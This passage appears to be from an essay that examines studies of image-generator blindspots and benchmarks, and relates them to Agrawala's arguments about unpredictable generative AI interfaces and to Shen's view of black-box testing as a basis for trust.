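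Other tests from 2026 suggest that image generators still struggle mostly with numbers and combinations. *DynEval* rates recent generators as strong on basic objects and scenes but weak on counting. Given a prompt for 51 raccoons in *NumBench*, generators often draw far fewer. When *WeGenBench* tested a prompt for five Mexican musicians with different instruments, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and ByteDance's Seedream-4.5 left out some instruments or gave them to the wrong players.

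*LogicVal* (Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama, 2026) used only coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders, which removed the difficulty of drawing the objects. Each prompt gave the number of objects and one or more logical conditions, such as "every cube has a sphere behind it". People then checked the pictures.

| Conditions in the prompt | 1 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 85% | 48% | 20% |
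| GPT-Image-2 | 58% | 20% | 0% |

On prompts with one condition, at most 0.1 per cent of either system's pictures contained a deformed object, so drawing the shapes was not the problem. When Abraham and colleagues ignored the total number of objects, GPT-Image-2's success rate on one condition rose from 58 to 83 per cent. They ran both systems at cheaper settings and made one picture per prompt, which may have lowered the results. OpenAI has since released a newer generator, described in its *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

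Gemini met six conditions at once in a fifth of its pictures, and it met between 91 and 98 per cent of single conditions that concerned only individual objects. *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, a survey by Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026), attributes failures to meet combined conditions to a fundamental design flaw in today's generators, an inability to handle logical composition, but "inability" is too strong a word given Gemini's results.

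All four older generators got the documents wrong, and newer tests show a roughly similar problem. For *ImagenWorld*, Sani, Ku and colleagues (2026) collected 20,000 human annotations of pictures from 14 models. The models did well on art and photorealistic images but struggled with screenshots and information graphics, which are flat and text-heavy like documents. The result doesn't show whether white space in particular is still a problem.

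Like CLIPScore, most of these tests check whether a picture matches its prompt, so they miss tendencies that the prompt doesn't mention. *RAIGen* instead examines what generators draw by default. It trains SAEs on the internal numbers of several generators and looks for entries that are seldom active but distinct from the typical picture. For the prompt "doctor", these included entries for female doctors and for doctors in framed portraits.

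The attributes they found appeared in about 20 per cent of pictures from both SD 1.4 and the larger SDXL. In the newer FLUX.1-schnell, they appeared in 11 per cent of pictures for a single prompt about a doctor. Twenty-five people who looked at sets of ten SD 1.4 pictures confirmed that the attributes were rare. On average, they saw each attribute in 0.7 of the ten pictures of a chief executive and 2.6 of the ten pictures of a sheriff.

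Newer generators may still be better despite these percentages, because the method picks out whatever is rare in each generator. The figures will be low for any generator, and the list of attributes differs from one to the next. The method also doesn't compare the pictures with real photographs, where doctors in framed portraits may be just as rare. The more useful finding is that the attributes appeared more often when the researchers added them to the prompt. On a measure of how unevenly a generator's pictures represent the attributes, where 0 is perfectly even, SD 1.4 fell from 0.50 to 0.22 and SDXL from 0.49 to 0.23. Those generators could draw the attributes but rarely did so unprompted, whereas Kandinsky generally failed to draw a bird feeder even when prompted.

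## What the findings add to Agrawala's case for predictable tools

Maneesh Agrawala, one of the study's authors, has written since 2023 about how people can't predict what a generative AI tool will produce. The study helps with part of this problem. A user who knows that Kandinsky generally fails to draw bird feeders can switch to another generator instead of rewording the prompt. But the study doesn't show what Kandinsky will draw in place of the feeder, and the researchers did not test whether their findings help anyone make pictures.

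### Why unpredictable tools are hard to use

Agrawala made his argument in a 2023 essay, *Unpredictable Black Boxes are Terrible Interfaces*, and returned to it in a talk of the same name in Toronto in April 2025. The argument is based on conceptual models, meaning people's ideas of how tools behave. People have a good conceptual model of a stove, for example, because they know that turning up the heat will make the pan hotter. In his lecture slides *Designing Generative AI for Iteration* (2023), Agrawala says that a good conceptual model lets users predict how the input controls affect the output.

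The abstract of Agrawala's talk (Data Sciences Institute, University of Toronto, 2025) argues that generative models are black boxes, so users cannot form a conceptual model of them and instead revise their prompts by trial and error until they get something suitable. Agrawala concludes that such interfaces are terrible and will remain so until someone finds a way to let users predict how an input will affect the output. He partly blames the ambiguity of natural language and a lack of "shared semantics", meaning that a person and a model may interpret the same words differently.

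Agrawala's slides show how long the process can take. He began with a prompt for Stanford's Memorial Church with neon signs in the style of *Blade Runner*. By the eighth version he had added rain, palm trees and a night market, and by the 21st he wanted stalls selling Japanese-style hot dogs and the look of an illustrated film still. He also quotes the graphics researcher Aaron Hertzmann, who says that a real artistic tool should extend the artist's abilities and not work like a slot machine.

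Not all 21 versions are evidence of a bad interface, though. A person who adds a night market on the eighth attempt may have had a new idea, and good work requires iteration, according to the slides. It would help to know what Agrawala expected from each prompt before he ran it.

His view had changed little by March 2026. In Stanford HAI's *Stanford Scholars Train Generative AI To Be Better Creative Collaborators* (2026), an article from the university's institute for human-centered AI, he calls the models "terrible collaborators" and says that creators have no way of knowing what a prompt will produce. In his example, a user asks for a suburban single-family home and gets a modern duplex. That overstates the problem, since the user did get a house. A more defensible claim is that users can predict a picture's subject but not its details, which make up most of an illustrator's job.

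### Smaller steps and clearer intentions

Agrawala's main remedy is to make trial and error easier. In his slides, he proposes that tools offer rapid, reversible and incremental actions. An action is incremental if it keeps most of the existing structure or is one simple step in a longer sequence. Rewording a prompt usually does neither, because the generator makes a whole new picture. For example, a user who asks for a darker sky above a church may also get a different church.

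Inpainting keeps the structure by regenerating only a selected part of the picture. ControlNet, which Agrawala developed with Lvmin Zhang and Anyi Rao in 2023, lets the user set the layout by supplying a second input alongside the prompt, such as a sketch or a human pose. The generator then fills in the detail. Stanford HAI compares this to how artists start with a rough sketch and then complete the drawing.

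For 3D scenes, Agrawala and his colleagues have a model write code that a program turns into the scene. If a chair is too tall, the user can find the number that sets its height and change it, which is far more predictable than asking for "a slightly lower chair". Agrawala leaves open how a tool should decide which structure to keep, and how to divide a task into steps that match the way people work.

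These remedies help most when people already know what they want. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023), which Agrawala co-authored, looks at an earlier stage, when someone using a large language model such as ChatGPT is still working out what to ask for. Conventional software has buttons and menus that show what it can do, whereas a prompt box accepts anything and gives little guidance. Someone who types "Write a toast for Taylor" will probably get something generic. A better prompt mentions the retirement party, the length, the humour and the golf, but the user has to think of these first.

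The "gulf of envisioning" is the authors' term for the distance between a person's initial intention and a prompt that gets a good result. They divide it into three gaps. The right-hand column below applies each gap to blindspots in an image generator.

| Gap | What the user doesn't know | Would a list of blindspots help? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | How to set a goal that the model can achieve | Yes, by ruling out some goals |
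| Instruction | How to phrase the request | Only by showing when rephrasing is unlikely to work |
| Intentionality | What to expect from the output | A little, by warning of stock elements such as wooden backgrounds |

The findings help with capability more narrowly than the table suggests. Elsewhere in the paper, the capability gap means a person's difficulty in spelling out how to do a task, and a list of blindspots doesn't make that easier.

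Subramonyam and colleagues also warn that people tend to fixate on the first solution they see, so someone who refines a first output step by step may polish a mediocre idea and never look at better ones. The incremental tools Agrawala proposes could make this worse, because they are designed to keep most of the picture. Showing several outputs at once and keeping a visual record of prompts and results, both of which the paper recommends, might counteract this. The researchers found these features by examining existing tools and did not measure how well they work.

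### What a known blindspot changes

Bohacek and colleagues don't present their study as part of this argument, so the connection is an interpretation. Their 2025 preprint cites ControlNet and another of Agrawala's papers but not the essay, and Stanford HAI's article about his work doesn't mention the study. The bird feeder is a good case for testing that interpretation.

A user who asks Kandinsky for a robin on a bird feeder might get a robin beside a dangling string. The cause could be bad luck with the starting noise, poor wording or a blindspot. The user can easily rule out luck by trying again, because if Kandinsky drew feeders in half its pictures, it would fail five times in a row only about 3 per cent of the time. Wording is harder to rule out, because there is always another phrase to try. Kandinsky generally failed across 50 different prompts in the stress test, so a user could keep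 rewording for a very long time. A user who knows about the blindspot can stop after the first picture and use SD 1.5, which could draw the feeder, or paste in a photograph of one.

The case also suggests a cause of unpredictability that Agrawala's abstract doesn't mention. The term "bird feeder" is hardly ambiguous, and SD 1.5 could draw one on request. Kandinsky occasionally drew a string or holder, which suggests it had linked the words to roughly the right object but still could not draw it. Agrawala says language is only partly to blame, and blindspots may account for some of the rest.

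Blindspots may limit Agrawala's remedies too. ControlNet lets a user decide where the feeder goes, but a generator that can't draw feeders might fill the space with something else. Inpainting with the same generator has the same weakness. A detailed sketch might help by supplying the feeder's shape, but the stress test used only text prompts, so it didn't cover this.

Rewording the prompt may be the right response to exaggerated concepts. A shop owner who knows that generators overproduce wooden backgrounds can ask for a plain white one from the start. The researchers stress-tested only suppressed concepts, so it is unclear whether this would work.

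What a user learns about one generator may not apply to another. The correlation between SD 1.5's scores and Kandinsky's is 0.46, so one set accounts for only about 21 per cent of the variation in the other (0.46² ≈ 0.21). For SD 1.5 and SD 2.1, the figure is about 67 per cent. Knowing a generator's weak spots is therefore more useful after upgrading it than after switching to a different product.

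### Looking up a blindspot

People have to find the relevant concept before they can use the findings. The authors built a web tool for exploring the scores and call this tool their core contribution. For each generator, it shows a map of 32,000 dots, one per concept, coloured from blue for suppressed to yellow for exaggerated. Selecting a dot opens a panel with statistics, representative real and generated images, and other concepts that often appear with the selected one. The tool also ranks the blindspots.

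Most of the concepts have no names, so the tool is better for a researcher browsing for surprises than for an illustrator with a question about bird feeders. Looking at every dot for five seconds would take about 44 hours. A programmer could use the released model to avoid this search by running a photograph of a bird feeder through DINOv2 and the SAE, noting which concepts become active, and looking up their scores.

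Names would make the concepts searchable. GPT-4o did well on a range of concepts once the researchers masked the rest of each image, so automatic naming looks feasible. But one picture may not be enough to choose the right name, since a patch of wood could activate a concept for wood grain, tabletops or brown surfaces in general.

The paper reports no user study. A simple one would give half the participants a list of a generator's blindspots. All participants would then guess, before running each prompt, whether the picture would contain the requested object. Agrawala's argument is about whether people can predict the output, and comparing the two groups' guesses would show whether the list helps them do so.

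### Testing behaviour without explaining it

The SAE analyses only finished pictures, so the study makes a generator's output easier to inspect but doesn't explain how the generator works. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2025) instead trained SAEs on the internal representations of a generator, SDXL Turbo.

This matters less for Agrawala's argument than the term "black box" suggests, because he asks for a way to predict outputs. Most people don't know how a microwave oven heats food, but they can predict what another minute will do to it.

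Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that people can trust a model without understanding its internals. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines they couldn't explain, and patients learn to trust their pacemakers. Shen, a researcher at the biotechnology company Genentech, treats trust as confidence that a model will do some specific thing. Anyone who can run the model at will can gather evidence of whether it will do that, so interpretability, or insight into how a model reaches its outputs, is unnecessary. It is also insufficient on many real problems, because a theory of how a complex system works can be wrong. Programmers test their code for the same reason, even after reading it carefully.

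The paper's title also calls black-box testing necessary, but Shen is more cautious in the text and grants that knowing the internals can be enough for simple models. The claim that testing is sufficient follows almost directly from his definitions, and he concedes that testing can take enormous effort in practice.

Agrawala complains about the effort users spend trying prompt after prompt, which is already a kind of black-box testing. Shen proposes that developers do most of the work and give users the results as "behaviour certificates", each pairing a piece of evidence with a conclusion about what the model will do.

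Much of the blindspot study fits this proposal. The researchers only needed to be able to run each generator as often as they liked. The bird feeder result works as a negative certificate, with 250 pictures from 50 prompts as evidence that Kandinsky will generally fail to draw a feeder. Shen suggests grading certificates from 1 to 5 for correctness, relevance and understandability. The bird feeder result would do well on understandability, but a score of 0.08 for an unnamed concept would do badly.

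The SAE fits less neatly. Shen warns that explanations create a second trust problem, because people must decide whether to trust the explanation, and the doubts about the SAE's dictionary are similar. But he also accepts that interpretability is especially useful for finding a model's failure points, including when nobody has defined exactly what to test. The SAE similarly helped the researchers pick out the bird feeder, and they then confirmed the failure by looking at the pictures, so a user can accept that result without trusting the SAE.

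Outsiders would find it harder to produce such certificates for closed commercial generators. Shen doesn't count access through a rate-limited web app as the ability to run a model at will, and repeating this study takes 10,000 pictures per generator.

Bohacek has also searched for weak spots in text models, with co-authors other than Agrawala. Their paper, *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, looks for gaps both in the models and in the benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to grade them. If a benchmark has no questions on a topic, a high score is little reason to trust the model on that topic.
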